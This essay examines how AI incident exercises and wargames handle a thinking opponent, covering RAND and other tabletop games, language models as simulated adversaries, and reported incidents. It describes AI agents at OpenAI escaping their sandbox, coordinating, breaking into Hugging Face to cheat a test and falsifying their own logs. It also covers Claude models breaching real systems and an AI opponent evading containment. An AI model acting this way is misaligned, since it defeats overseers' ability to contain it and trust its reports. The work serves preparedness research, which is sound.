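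RAND intends to run the scenario again and may let players trace the attack quickly or give them better-protected infrastructure. Quick tracing would show how officials use good information but not whether they could get it, because the designers would still decide what the tracing revealed.

### Scripted campaigns by China and by criminals

In a second RAND scenario, Societal Warfare, the adversary is China, which exploits Americans' anger about jobs lost to AI and their fears about AI safety, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on the scenario covers seven two-hour games between June 2025 and April 2026. The players included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. RAND describes them playing only American security advisers, so the Chinese campaign appears to have been scripted.

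The note-takers could see directly that the players struggled to tell protest from foreign influence, hacking and physical attack, and to decide on a response in time. RAND also lists as a finding that hostile propaganda succeeds because its targets already distrust the government and AI companies, not because it is convincing. But nobody is reported to have played the American public, so this was the players' opinion about a campaign whose effects the designers had written. A person playing China could at least have changed the message when the Americans found a good rebuttal.

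RAND has also summarised 26 games held between June 2025 and February 2026 across five scenarios. Two are about energy, one in Europe and one on the Korean Peninsula, and the others are called Remote Control, Cyber Surprise, and Business and Civil Society. The summary doesn't identify who chose the adversary's moves, and this may have differed between scenarios. *Infinite Potential*, a separate RAND study of economic disruption, also covers 26 games, held between April 2025 and May 2026. Both include Business and Civil Society games, so adding the totals would probably count some games twice.

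In nearly every economic game, players warned that AI could displace workers faster than retraining schemes and unemployment systems could cope. A script can handle much of that because it involves no opponent studying the government's plans. Players also feared that a few AI companies could resist oversight and capture the political process. A participant could have played one of these companies, since a real company can study the government's plans.

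Some RAND scenarios have less need for an opponent. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants about an AI-generated virus that escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. After the virus escapes, organisers can treat it much as Event 201 treated its coronavirus.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which officials faced criminals. RAND Europe ran the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each one, 15 to 20 serving senior officials played members of the Cabinet. In the first turn, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, for large-scale cyber-attacks. In the second, an equally capable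 competitor to FlowGPT appears. It has few safeguards and is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download it and run it on their own computers.

The second turn imitates a thinking opponent quite cleverly. If a government restricted FlowGPT, real criminals would look for another model, so the designers supplied one. But they could prepare only one countermove. If one Cabinet restricted FlowGPT and another focused on protecting hospitals and power stations, criminals would have a reason to change models in the first case and targets in the second. Because the second turn is fixed, both Cabinets face the new model.

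Someone could also have played FlowGPT's developer, as a company with something to hide. The officials depended on what the company chose to tell them about its model's risks, and acting against it meant admitting that the state had backed the wrong firm. Shamir and colleagues describe all the players as Cabinet members, so the company's answers probably came from the briefing. A person playing its chief executive, with a share price to protect, might have disclosed less.

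The clearest finding, which didn't require an opponent, was that the officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem instead of responding. They wanted to agree on thresholds beforehand. They also lacked a baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was, so they could not decide what to protect first.

### Someone plays China

*Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation that the Institute for Security and Technology held on 8 April 2025 at a Johns Hopkins symposium in Washington. Some participants played American bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, while others played foreign powers, including China. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company, and later learnt of signs of foreign interference, weak points in infrastructure, and the possibility that China had developed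 AGI.

People therefore chose what China did, within whatever limits the organisers set. China was probably a thinking opponent, but the institute doesn't describe its moves or say whether they changed what happened next. The new intelligence may have arrived on a preset schedule, as in Dark Winter. The published list of roles doesn't include the AI that might have escaped. That may have been deliberate, because the American players first had to find out whether there had been a loss of control at all, and organisers can create that problem with an ambiguous report, without anyone playing the AI.

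One participant, Peter Huang, said, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual". He also doubted that anyone could write a plan to cover every such crisis. His remark matches what RAND's players said that spring, although people in both groups already took the subject seriously enough to attend.

### Someone plays the AI

Steven Adler played the AI in a session of the AI Futures Project's exercise, which follows *AI 2027*, the group's forecast of superhuman AI by the end of 2027. He describes the session, which had about a dozen participants, in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. One person played the American president, another his chief of staff, and a third the whole AI safety community.

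He began by rolling dice to determine the AI's values. The resulting AI wasn't evil, but if forced to choose, it would put its own preservation ahead of doing right by humanity. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, during which the AI became more capable, including at building its successors. A facilitator from the project guided the game.

The course of events was partly fixed because AI progress followed the pace of the forecast. But Adler chose what the AI did with its growing abilities and could respond to the president. Unlike the attackers in Locked Shields, he chose his targets as well as his methods, within the values he had rolled.

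The dice are useful because if the AI were always hostile, experienced players would attack it in the first round, whereas a real government might have to decide while the evidence was still unclear. A player in another session reported that the companies' safety tests missed the AI's desire for power because they mainly checked for flagrant misconduct, which the AI avoided. A scripted exercise could include the same failure only if its designers had thought of it first.

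Adler, who played the AI, admits that his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's would be. If the humans lose even to him, they have some reason to worry, but if they win, they have learnt little about how they would do against a cleverer opponent.

Even a loss depends on how the facilitator rules on whether the AI persuades a minister or breaks into a data centre, and a facilitator who expects AI to be very powerful may rule in its favour. The player from the other session wasn't sure that real AI systems would be as persuasive as they were in the game. This is a serious objection because persuasion was one of the main ways the AI gained influence in that session.

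### Rival teams in Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising has the longest published record of free play about AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. They took almost 200 hours in total, about four and a half hours each, and usually had 8 to 12 players. In most groups the players already knew each other, and four of the games were for AI companies.

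In the version that set the basic rules, two teams play states and two play technology companies, all racing to develop advanced AI. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions of any kind and decides how to spend its research effort. Teams commit to their moves before learning what the others have done, and the facilitator then resolves all the moves together. A team can keep a move secret, and the facilitator then resolves it privately. Numbers for military, cyber and diplomatic strength and for budget help determine which moves succeed.

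Every team is therefore a thinking opponent for the others. A company that sees a rival pull ahead can steal its research, ask its government for help or propose an agreement, and the rival can respond on the next turn. This resembles the Prussian *Kriegsspiel*, with an umpire who uses both tables and judgment to decide outcomes.

The theft of AI companies' secrets was among the most common events, and the thieves often took model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learnt. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that players running companies tended to stress safety to governments while neglecting it internally. When one bloc fell behind, it often used military action to stop the other from deploying its most advanced AI. Agreements were hard to reach, and players often deceived each other even after signing one.

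Free play is good at producing findings like the one about companies, since no briefing told them to mislead regulators. But later versions gave teams their own victory conditions, and players who want to win may cut corners more readily than executives who could go to prison.

Other findings depend more on the game's rules. The facilitators report that governments in the game react slowly and fall behind the companies, but they also explain that they designed it so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early. The players could have avoided this outcome and mostly didn't, which is some evidence about the players but weaker evidence about real governments.

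The researchers acknowledge other limits. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, and wrote the paper. They filled in a record form after only 17 of the 43 games. At least 39 games included people with AI expertise, but the players came largely from circles already interested in AI's risks. Even American players found it hard to switch quickly between playing presidents of opposing parties.

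Nobody in the game plays the AI. When a team develops a very advanced system, the facilitator decides how safe it is. The game is therefore useful for studying how a race between people might lead to a loss of control, but not how they would cope with an AI that resisted them.

### What AI companies disclose

AI companies say little about their own exercises. According to an Axios report of 9 October 2026, reprinted in Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies are privately rehearsing for the public and political revolt that might follow an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely cause of one is a cyber-attack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI told Axios that teams in its preparedness exercises "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", and that it doesn't regard these scenarios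 as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Its safety policy, as updated in May 2025, called for incident readiness exercises, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025).

OpenAI describes a tabletop exercise but doesn't make clear whether anyone plays an attacker or an AI. Axios reports that the planning includes "red-teaming for worst-case scenarios", but companies use "red-teaming" to mean either playing an enemy or looking for flaws in a plan.

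The planning that Axios describes is mainly political. The companies want to educate members of Congress before a disaster, and their planners assume that Democrats would move quickly to shut AI down after one. Preparing for that is reasonable, but it concerns the days after an incident, not how to stop one. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions that OpenAI's models had already escaped their testing environments, so an incident is not hypothetical. The companies may well rehearse containment too, and have security reasons for not describing it.

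### Who chose the adversary's moves

| Exercise | Adversary in the story | Who chose its moves | Did they answer the players? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's tabletops | Attackers of an AI system | Not announced | Unknown |
| Robot Insurgency | Runaway AI agents | The designers, beforehand | No |
| Societal Warfare | China | Apparently the designers | Apparently not |
| European officials' exercises | Criminals using AI | Apparently the designers | Apparently not |
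| Institute for Security and Technology | China, and possibly an AI | Participants, for China | Probably, for China |
| AI Futures Project | An AI, sometimes hostile | A participant | Yes |
| Intelligence Rising | Rival states and companies | The other teams | Yes, but no one plays the AI |
| OpenAI's own exercises | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Unknown |

### Why organisers leave the opponent out

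RAND's reasons for its format explain much of the pattern. Smith and colleagues wanted a two-hour exercise that needed no preparation by the players, so that they could repeat it with many groups. They expect governments to make AI policy largely in response to crises, and they use the exercises to collect the questions, abilities and plans that officials would want in a crisis. A single scripted problem also lets them compare the groups and count how many raised the same issue.

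CISA's stated aims also fit a scripted exercise. It wanted to find out how companies and agencies share information, and planners can test much of that with a fixed story.

At the AI Futures Project's pace of 30 minutes a round, a two-hour session could fit in about three rounds of free play after the briefing, with only one extra player needed for the AI. Time alone didn't determine every organiser's choice of format, either. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* grew out of a full-day exercise that the Canadian think tank held in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and Cabinet.

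The harder problem is adjudication, which means deciding what happens as a result of the players' moves. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that the simplest games usually don't need it, because the players' decisions have no effect on the story. Once an opponent can act, a referee has to rule on questions such as whether a runaway AI can copy itself to another data centre before engineers cut the connection, and nobody has good figures for that. Full-scale wargames handle such questions better, but they can take a year or more to plan and need a large staff.

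Organisers who use a script instead of a referee still make some of the rulings a referee would make. Robot Insurgency had the agents spread all over the world within a week, and players could not contest this, whereas they could at least have asked a referee to explain it.

Adler's admission points to another obstacle, since even a good human player is a poor stand-in for a machine that thinks faster than any person. The Washington think tank CSIS tried a different solution in *Red Kraken*, where an AI agent played China and attacked logistics software that the Americans had left undefended when they spread their defences elsewhere.

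## Can an AI model play the opponent?

An AI model can play the enemy by making an adversary's decisions in a war game, as the agent playing China did in *Red Kraken*, or by attacking a simulated network while people defend it. A model is available at any hour and can play the same game hundreds of times, which no human red team could do. Researchers have only begun to test whether its choices resemble those of a real enemy.

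### Models compared with human players

Most of this research uses language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. For an early comparison, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had 214 national security experts in 48 teams advise an American president during a simulated crisis near Taiwan. Three of OpenAI's models then simulated whole teams in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for ten actions and GPT-4o, the newest of the three, for nine. When the researchers told the models that every player on a team was a pacifist, or an "aggressive sociopath", the choices did not change significantly.

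Those models are now obsolete, and the study had two other limits as a test of whether a model can play the opponent. The models played the American side, which organisers can usually fill with real officials. The second round began the same way whatever a team had done in the first, so no model had to react to an enemy.

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, tested six newer models on four crisis simulations that American universities had run with students. Each student group played a country, company or agency and chose one economic, one security and one political action from lists of three to six. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second, after the crisis had developed.

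Someone choosing at random from three to six options would match the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time. The models therefore did roughly as well as guessing in the second round, when an opponent has to respond to what has happened. But the comparison rests on 45 decisions and doesn't include a second group of students playing the same roles, who might not have matched the first group much more often.

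The models' stated reasons were mostly about stability and cooperation, and rarely about how to beat a rival. Their choices matched the students' most closely in a simulation of an American wildfire and least closely in one about rivalry in the Arctic. This suggests that a model is a better stand-in for a relief agency than for a hostile state. But the wildfire simulation had only one round, and agreement was generally higher in first rounds.

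### Opponents that never concede

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) found much more aggressive behaviour when he set three models against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models bluffed readily. Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time when little was at stake, but once nuclear weapons were involved it usually went further than it had announced.

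Organisers would value an opponent that deceives like this. But in all 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any of them took, returning to the starting position, made up about 7 per cent of choices. Players who practised diplomacy against these models would learn that offers never work, although real governments have often ended crises by making concessions.

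The scenario also changed how the models played. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and rarely used nuclear weapons in them. It won six of the eight games with a deadline and used nuclear weapons in all eight. Most exercises have a deadline of some kind, if only the end of the session, so organisers could make the enemy more reckless without meaning to. Payne warns that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so he can't fully separate its effect from that of the rest of the scenario. He also had no human players, and people might have escalated just as fast under the same rules.

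GPT-5.2 also took part in Solopova's simulations, where it remained fairly steady, probably because the games were different. Payne's always ended with a winner, while the students' simulations included allies, charities and companies with shared problems. Payne's results are similar to those of an older study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), in which five models ran eight imaginary nations through three scenarios. All the models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly later. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), which reviews that study, adds that nobody could find a predictable pattern in the decisions.

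### A different enemy in every run

The think tank behind *Red Kraken* has tested whether models answer consistently. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models, varying the wording and the country the model advised. It asked each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. On questions about escalating a crisis, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 per cent of cases, and at least four times in 67 per cent. The researchers shuffled the options each time, which may explain some of the disagreement.

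The models also differed in how often they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use, from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Seven of the eight chose those options most often when advising North Korea. That may be good strategy for a weak state or a stereotype the models learned in training, and the researchers say they can't tell which from their design. Organisers who pick a model are therefore also picking how aggressive the enemy will be, and the country the enemy represents may change that too.

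This inconsistency can help in training, because players who repeatedly face the same permanent opposing force learn its habits, and a model that varies its choices is harder to predict. However, the inconsistency is a problem for organisers who want to compare towns fairly. They could play each town's plan against the model a hundred times and compare averages, but only if the plan could be written down and the games run without people.

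The variation may shrink as models become more capable. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reviews experiments in which models play simple economic games, and reports that more capable models tend to be more predictable. Jensen's results suggest that models' crisis decisions had not yet become more predictable.

### An attack range with nobody defending

Models have a clearer record as attackers on simulated networks, because a computer can check whether a break-in succeeded. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

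AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May AISI reported that a newer version had finished in six of ten attempts. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least that much nearly one time in five, so these scores alone are weak evidence of progress. The newer version also finished a second range, which imitates industrial controls and which the April version never finished, in three of ten attempts.

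AISI says that neither range had active defenders or defensive software, and that the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. This is the reverse of Dark Winter, where officials responded to an attack but nobody played the attackers. The results show that a model can work through a long attack on a poorly protected network, but not whether it would notice that a defender had seen it and change course, as a thinking opponent would.

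This limits what organisers could conclude if they used such a model as a red team. The newer version failed to take over an undefended network in four of its ten attempts. If each of the sixteen blue teams in an exercise like Locked Shields faced one such attack, about six would keep their network without doing anything. The organisers would have to run the model against undefended copies first and credit the teams only for doing better than those copies did. They would also learn more by counting the steps the model completed than by recording only whether it finished.

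AISI plans to add monitoring and real-time incident response to its ranges, and The Decoder reported after the May results that the work had begun. Locked Shields already has human defenders, and both sides use AI tools, but people direct the attacks.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a real company that had defenders and whose website developers use to share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, and had switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access, but they found each other, got online and broke into the company's systems. They ran programs on dozens of its servers and copied some private data.

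Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and reasoning for METR, which evaluates AI systems. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. One agent assigned tasks to hundreds of others. The agents' main goal was to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

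OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the break-in didn't raise the models' scores, and that most of the models already had the answer they needed. An adviser writing a script about a runaway AI would probably have given it a more ambitious goal.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How people responded |
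|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left each other messages and reached the internet during training | One OpenAI team noticed, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not understand its significance |
| 27 June | Set off an alert while exploring OpenAI's internal network | Responders traced the activity to the test, and the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop it |
| 4 to 7 July | Overloaded an internal service until it failed | Staff repaired it, removed the agents' access and resumed the tests |
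| 8 July | Got back on the internet and began messaging again | OpenAI did not detect it |
| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced an attack on 16 July, and OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19 and 20 July | Took control of a group of OpenAI's computers | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and connect them with the attack |

About three weeks passed between the June alert and the end of the tests. The responders on 27 June correctly identified the source of the activity but judged it unimportant. A scripted exercise could easily test that judgement by giving an on-call engineer the same alert and seeing whether she stops the run. But to write that exercise before June, a planner would have had to imagine agents that cooperate without permission, and OpenAI's staff had seen signs of this without understanding them.

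OpenAI also took nine days from the start of the break-in to discover that its own agents were responsible. In RAND's Robot Insurgency, the designers supplied that answer after a week. OpenAI had the agents' records, but according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), it found out only when it asked the victim, Hugging Face, to cancel some stolen credentials and learnt that Hugging Face had already done so. It mattered here that OpenAI knew whom to call, which was also the modest result of CISA's first tabletop exercise.

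The agents had also obtained credentials for Hugging Face's staff messaging system, the kind of danger that most groups in Robot Insurgency overlooked.

The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. Agents with impossible tasks looked for a way out of the test. A blue team that defends its network perfectly also gives the attacking agent an impossible task, so a live agent may be most likely to break out of an exercise when the defenders are doing well.

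The agents also tampered with their own records. Wijk and colleagues found false entries, all small, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they checked. An after-action review that relied on the red team's own log could be misled by such entries. The investigation was also limited, because the investigators spent six days at OpenAI, the company could redact what they published, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents they call "often-unreliable".

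### Three breaches that nobody noticed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation with no internet connection, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor that ran the test environment.

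In four of the runs, the contractor had given the fictional target a name that matched a real website. Claude had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real one and obtained data from it. In another run, a model published a harmful software package in a public library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In the last run, a model searched about 9,000 targets and broke into one of them.

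Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but a single run affected 15 systems. The earliest breaches happened in April, and neither Anthropic nor its contractor noticed them until the review in July. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed either. Covert testers at airports deliberately looked for the same weakness and found it, but here the testers didn't know they were testing anyone.

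People in an exercise usually know where it ends. A blue team member in Estonia who comes across a real bank's website will stop and ask someone. Claude had only its instructions to go by, and they were wrong. Anthropic thinks a human player would probably have realized this was no longer an exercise after going to as much trouble as one model did to publish its package, which included searching for a phone number to open an account.

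The company describes the breaches as closer to an operational failure than a failure in how it trained the models. That is fair for most of what happened, but less convincing for the four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real and did not stop. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

### Does a model told to go rogue behave like a real rogue?

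Exercise planners could instruct a model to play an AI that has escaped human control. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) tested something similar in games where one model plays an AI that tries to win trust and escape, a second plays its guard, and a third acts as referee. The researchers ran 50 games for each pairing and left out one model because it refused to play. Stronger models did not escape more often, which the researchers think may be because the models all used similar strategies.

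Supporters of such role-play can point out that a model's skills don't depend on its motives. If a model playing the villain gets past the responders, a model that really wanted to escape could probably do so too. Supporters can also point to the Anthropic incidents, in which models that believed they were in an exercise did to real companies what they would have done to fictional ones. Behaviour in an exercise is therefore good evidence of behaviour outside it, at least for a model that can't tell the difference.

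However, the planners write the opponent's goal, so the exercise can't reveal what goals a real system would pursue. The agents at OpenAI had no instruction to go rogue. They were trying to pass a test, and some saw that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One paused for that reason, but another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

A Hugging Face employee who studied the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been rather cautious. Fortune suggested that the models might not have considered their actions cheating. In the report that Wijk and colleagues published four weeks later, the agents' reasoning shows that many knew they were cheating. Planners are unlikely to guess an agent's motive correctly in advance if people who had studied the attack could misjudge it afterwards.

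A model's belief about whether a situation is real can also change what it does, and the three models in Anthropic's incidents responded differently. Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real target. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then convinced itself that it was not. An unreleased research model decided that its target was real and stopped, so an exercise would have made it look more dangerous than it was. A model that had learnt to behave well whenever it suspected a test would instead seem safer in an exercise than it really was. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison.

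Role-play is therefore better suited to simulating the opponent's methods than its aims. Telling a model to escape can test whether responders notice and shut out an intruder that works faster than they do. It can't show how likely an escape is, or what the system would do afterwards. To cover more possible motives, planners could vary the goal between runs, as the AI Futures Project does by rolling dice for its human player, and include an aim as ordinary as passing a test.

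## How should an AI incident exercise with a thinking opponent be run?

Researchers have so far written more about plans for AI emergencies than about how to rehearse them. The clearest recommendation on exercises comes from Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. They want AI developers to write escalation protocols, which are rules for who must be told of a problem and who then takes charge, and to "conduct regular training exercises" to make sure the protocols work. They do not specify what format the exercises should take.

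They also describe weaknesses that an exercise could measure. Developers have not agreed on how to escalate a risk, and there is no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Companies test models before release and monitor them afterwards, but few independent evaluators check the results. Containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

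Developers now also have legal reasons to prepare. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) note that California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both include obligations to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of AI systems.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control. It makes no recommendations about exercises, but its distinction between accidental and adversarial incidents is useful for planning them. In an accidental incident, automated systems may react to each other faster than people can follow, and the trouble ends when someone breaks the link between them. For these incidents, the paper recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs like the rules that halt stock trading in a steep fall.

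In an adversarial incident, the AI system works against the responders and adapts to what they do. Gruetzemacher recommends escalating in deliberate steps, from isolating one system to disrupting networks and finally shutting down infrastructure such as power. More senior people have to authorise each higher step, and nobody should relax a step until a check confirms that the threat has gone.

The distinction suggests which format suits which incident, though he doesn't draw that conclusion. Organisers can script an accidental incident or run it on a computer model, as they could with a virus, but an adversarial one needs somebody to play the adversary. The design below is an inference from that distinction and from the exercises described earlier. Neither Gruetzemacher nor the RAND researchers proposed it, and nobody has tried it as a whole.

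### Choosing the opponent

A human attacker is a sensible choice of opponent for an organisation's first exercise. The role is the easiest to fill, because security companies employ people who break into networks for a living. Referees can also compare the player's moves with real break-ins.

A foreign state may gain from an incident it did not cause, by spreading a false account of events or pressing a territorial claim while the responders are busy. Someone who has worked on that country can play it. The London think tank Chatham House (2026) recommends diplomatic back-channels for AI crises, similar to the "red phones" of the Cold War. The person playing the foreign state can answer a call an hour late or ask for something in return, which tests a back-channel much better than a scripted message saying that the call went through.

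If the opponent is an AI system, two or three people should share the role, including someone who studies how AI models behave and someone who attacks networks. They should draw the system's aim by lot from a list that includes ordinary aims, such as finishing a job. To choose its methods, they could start with the seven warning signs in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026). One is scheming, defined as covertly pursuing other goals while appearing aligned with what people want. Evaluators can then record which of the seven signs the responders noticed.

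The responders shouldn't know which opponent they face, since RAND's players in Robot Insurgency gave opposite advice depending on whom they blamed.

### What it sees and how fast it moves

The opponent should see public statements, the effects of the response on its own operations, and any message the responders send over a channel it has broken into. The organisers can decide at the start which channels those are, and a clerk in the control group can pass the messages on. If the responders switch to telephones that the opponent can't listen to, the clerk stops passing on their messages. The opponent needs some information to adapt to the response, or a script would do just as well. But if it could read everything, the responders would learn that changing channels is pointless.

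An AI's speed is harder for a human player to imitate. Gruetzemacher warns that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions, and the Institute for Security and Technology concluded from its simulation that current crisis response models may not suit the speed and ambiguity of AI threats. Organisers can compensate by stopping the responders' clock while the opponent plans. The opponent can also write standing orders of the form "if they do this, I do that", which the referees apply at once.

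Organisers should fix the pace beforehand, and allowing the opponent one reply to each containment step is probably a good start. If the opponent makes ten moves before anyone responds, the players learn only that people are too slow. The exercise should also help them decide which steps to automate, so the responders could write one or two circuit breakers, or automatic cut-offs, before play. The opponent could then trip one on purpose to cut off a hospital, which might make the responders reluctant to rely on automatic cut-offs again.

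### Who rules, and who may overrule

Two referees should come from outside the organisations taking part, one who knows networks and AI systems, and one who has worked in government. They shouldn't also run the timetable, as the control group did in Millennium Challenge 2002. When a result is uncertain, the referees write down the chance of success and their reasons, then roll dice. The chances will be guesses, but others can dispute them afterwards.

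According to Chatham House, private companies control most of the data on what AI systems can do and how they fail. The developer's engineers may therefore know better than the referees whether a move would work, but their employer would like its system to look controllable. The engineers could advise the referees in writing and leave the ruling to the referees.

Only the exercise director should be able to overrule the referees, and only for safety, a real emergency or a deadline that can't move. The director writes down the reason and the time, and the person leading the opponent's side adds any objection. The first result stays in the record, and play restarts as a separate run.

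### One day, from first alert to replay

Suppose a company that develops AI agents, the company that hosts its computers, and a government crisis desk hold a joint exercise. About twenty people respond, three play the AI system, and two referee. The responders know the date but not the scenario. They make real phone calls to each other, but the computers and accounts in the scenario are simulated.

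| Time | What happens | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 08:30 | Briefing on the rules and on how to stop play | |
| 09:00 | Scripted opening | Alerting and authority |
| 10:15 | Organisers record the results and set a fixed starting position | |
| 10:30 | Free play, rounds 1 to 4 | Detection, deception, adaptation |
| 12:30 | Lunch, with the two sides apart | |
| 13:15 | Free play, rounds 5 and 6 | The same, with tired people |
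| 14:30 | Replay of the decisive hour, with the opponent's reasoning | What each side believed |
| 15:30 | The responders play that hour again | Whether a change helps |
| 16:00 | Corrections, each with a deadline and a person responsible | |

The exercise opens with four injects. At 09:00 the developer's on-call engineer gets an alert that an AI agent has used a password nobody gave it. At 09:20 the hosting company's duty manager notices odd activity from the same customer. At 09:40 a journalist calls the crisis desk. At 10:00 the hosting company asks the developer to stop all its agents, including some that handle bookings for a hospital.

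Evaluators record how long the news takes to reach someone who can stop the agents, whether that person knows she has the authority, and when each organisation declares an emergency. The first inject requires the same judgement that OpenAI's on-call staff had to make in June 2026. Everyone then starts free play from the same position, so a company that did badly before 10:15 can still benefit from the rest of the day.

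Each round of free play lasts half an hour and covers one hour in the story. The responders have twenty minutes to act. Then their clock stops for ten minutes while the opponent answers and the referees rule. During that pause, each responder writes one line on what they think is happening.

### One exchange of moves

In round 3, the responders decide to disconnect the group of computers running the agent. The hosting company wants to warn its other customers, so the incident leader announces over the developer's ordinary messaging system that the disconnection will happen at the start of the next hour in the story.

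The opponent has been able to read that system since the start. Its aim, drawn by lot, is to finish the job its developer gave it. It chooses to move its work elsewhere before the deadline and then keep quiet. The referees give this a 70 per cent chance of success, and the dice roll succeeds. They note that the chance would have been 20 per cent if the responders had not allowed an hour's warning.

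In round 4 the hosting company disconnects the computers, and no more alerts arrive. The incident leader declares the incident contained, and the crisis desk tells ministers. After lunch the developer reconnects the computers. In round 6 a second hosting company reports the same odd activity.

The responders planned to disconnect the computers and wait for new alerts, and when none came, everyone took that as proof that the plan had worked. Nobody had the job of checking by other means whether the agent was still running somewhere, and nobody asked who else could read the announcement. In a scripted exercise, the planners would probably have used the next inject to tell the responders that the activity had stopped, because they wanted to move on to recovery. The responders would then have finished the exercise believing their plan was sound.

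Gruetzemacher's rule that each step stays in force until someone has verified the result would have prevented the mistake. But he leaves verification methods out of his framework, so the responders could not have looked up how to verify the result there. RAND's Girven lists credible technical verification among the needs that recurred across six of its AI exercises.

The finding does not depend on the dice. If the opponent's move had failed, the responders would have been right that the agent was contained, but they still would not have checked. The winner depends much more on luck. At the referees' figures, over three containment steps, the opponent would get away at least once 97 per cent of the time against a team that announced each step, and 49 per cent of the time against a team that announced none. Because even a careful team would lose about half of these exercises, evaluators should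 score the decisions and give the result little weight.

At the replay, the organisers show the lines the responders wrote during the pauses side by side with the opponent's notes from the same minutes. The responders can see when they began to believe something false and why the opponent wanted them to believe it. Then they play round 3 again, perhaps making the arrangements by telephone and asking the second hosting company to search its own systems before anyone declares success.

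### Nobody knows how such a system would act

This objection is correct, and it limits what organisers can claim. A person playing an AI system cannot show what goals a real one would have or whether a plan would defeat it, and neither can a model told to go rogue.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) draws on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where experts also prepare for threats without knowing their exact nature or timing. They can look for gaps that would matter against many different opponents. For example, an announcement that the intruder can read is a mistake whether the intruder is a criminal, a foreign service or a software agent trying to finish its work. Organisers can check for such gaps by repeating the same free play with a different aim for the AI and seeing which gaps appear both times. A gap that appears only when the AI has one peculiar aim deserves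 less money.

### Does an opponent who always wins teach helplessness?

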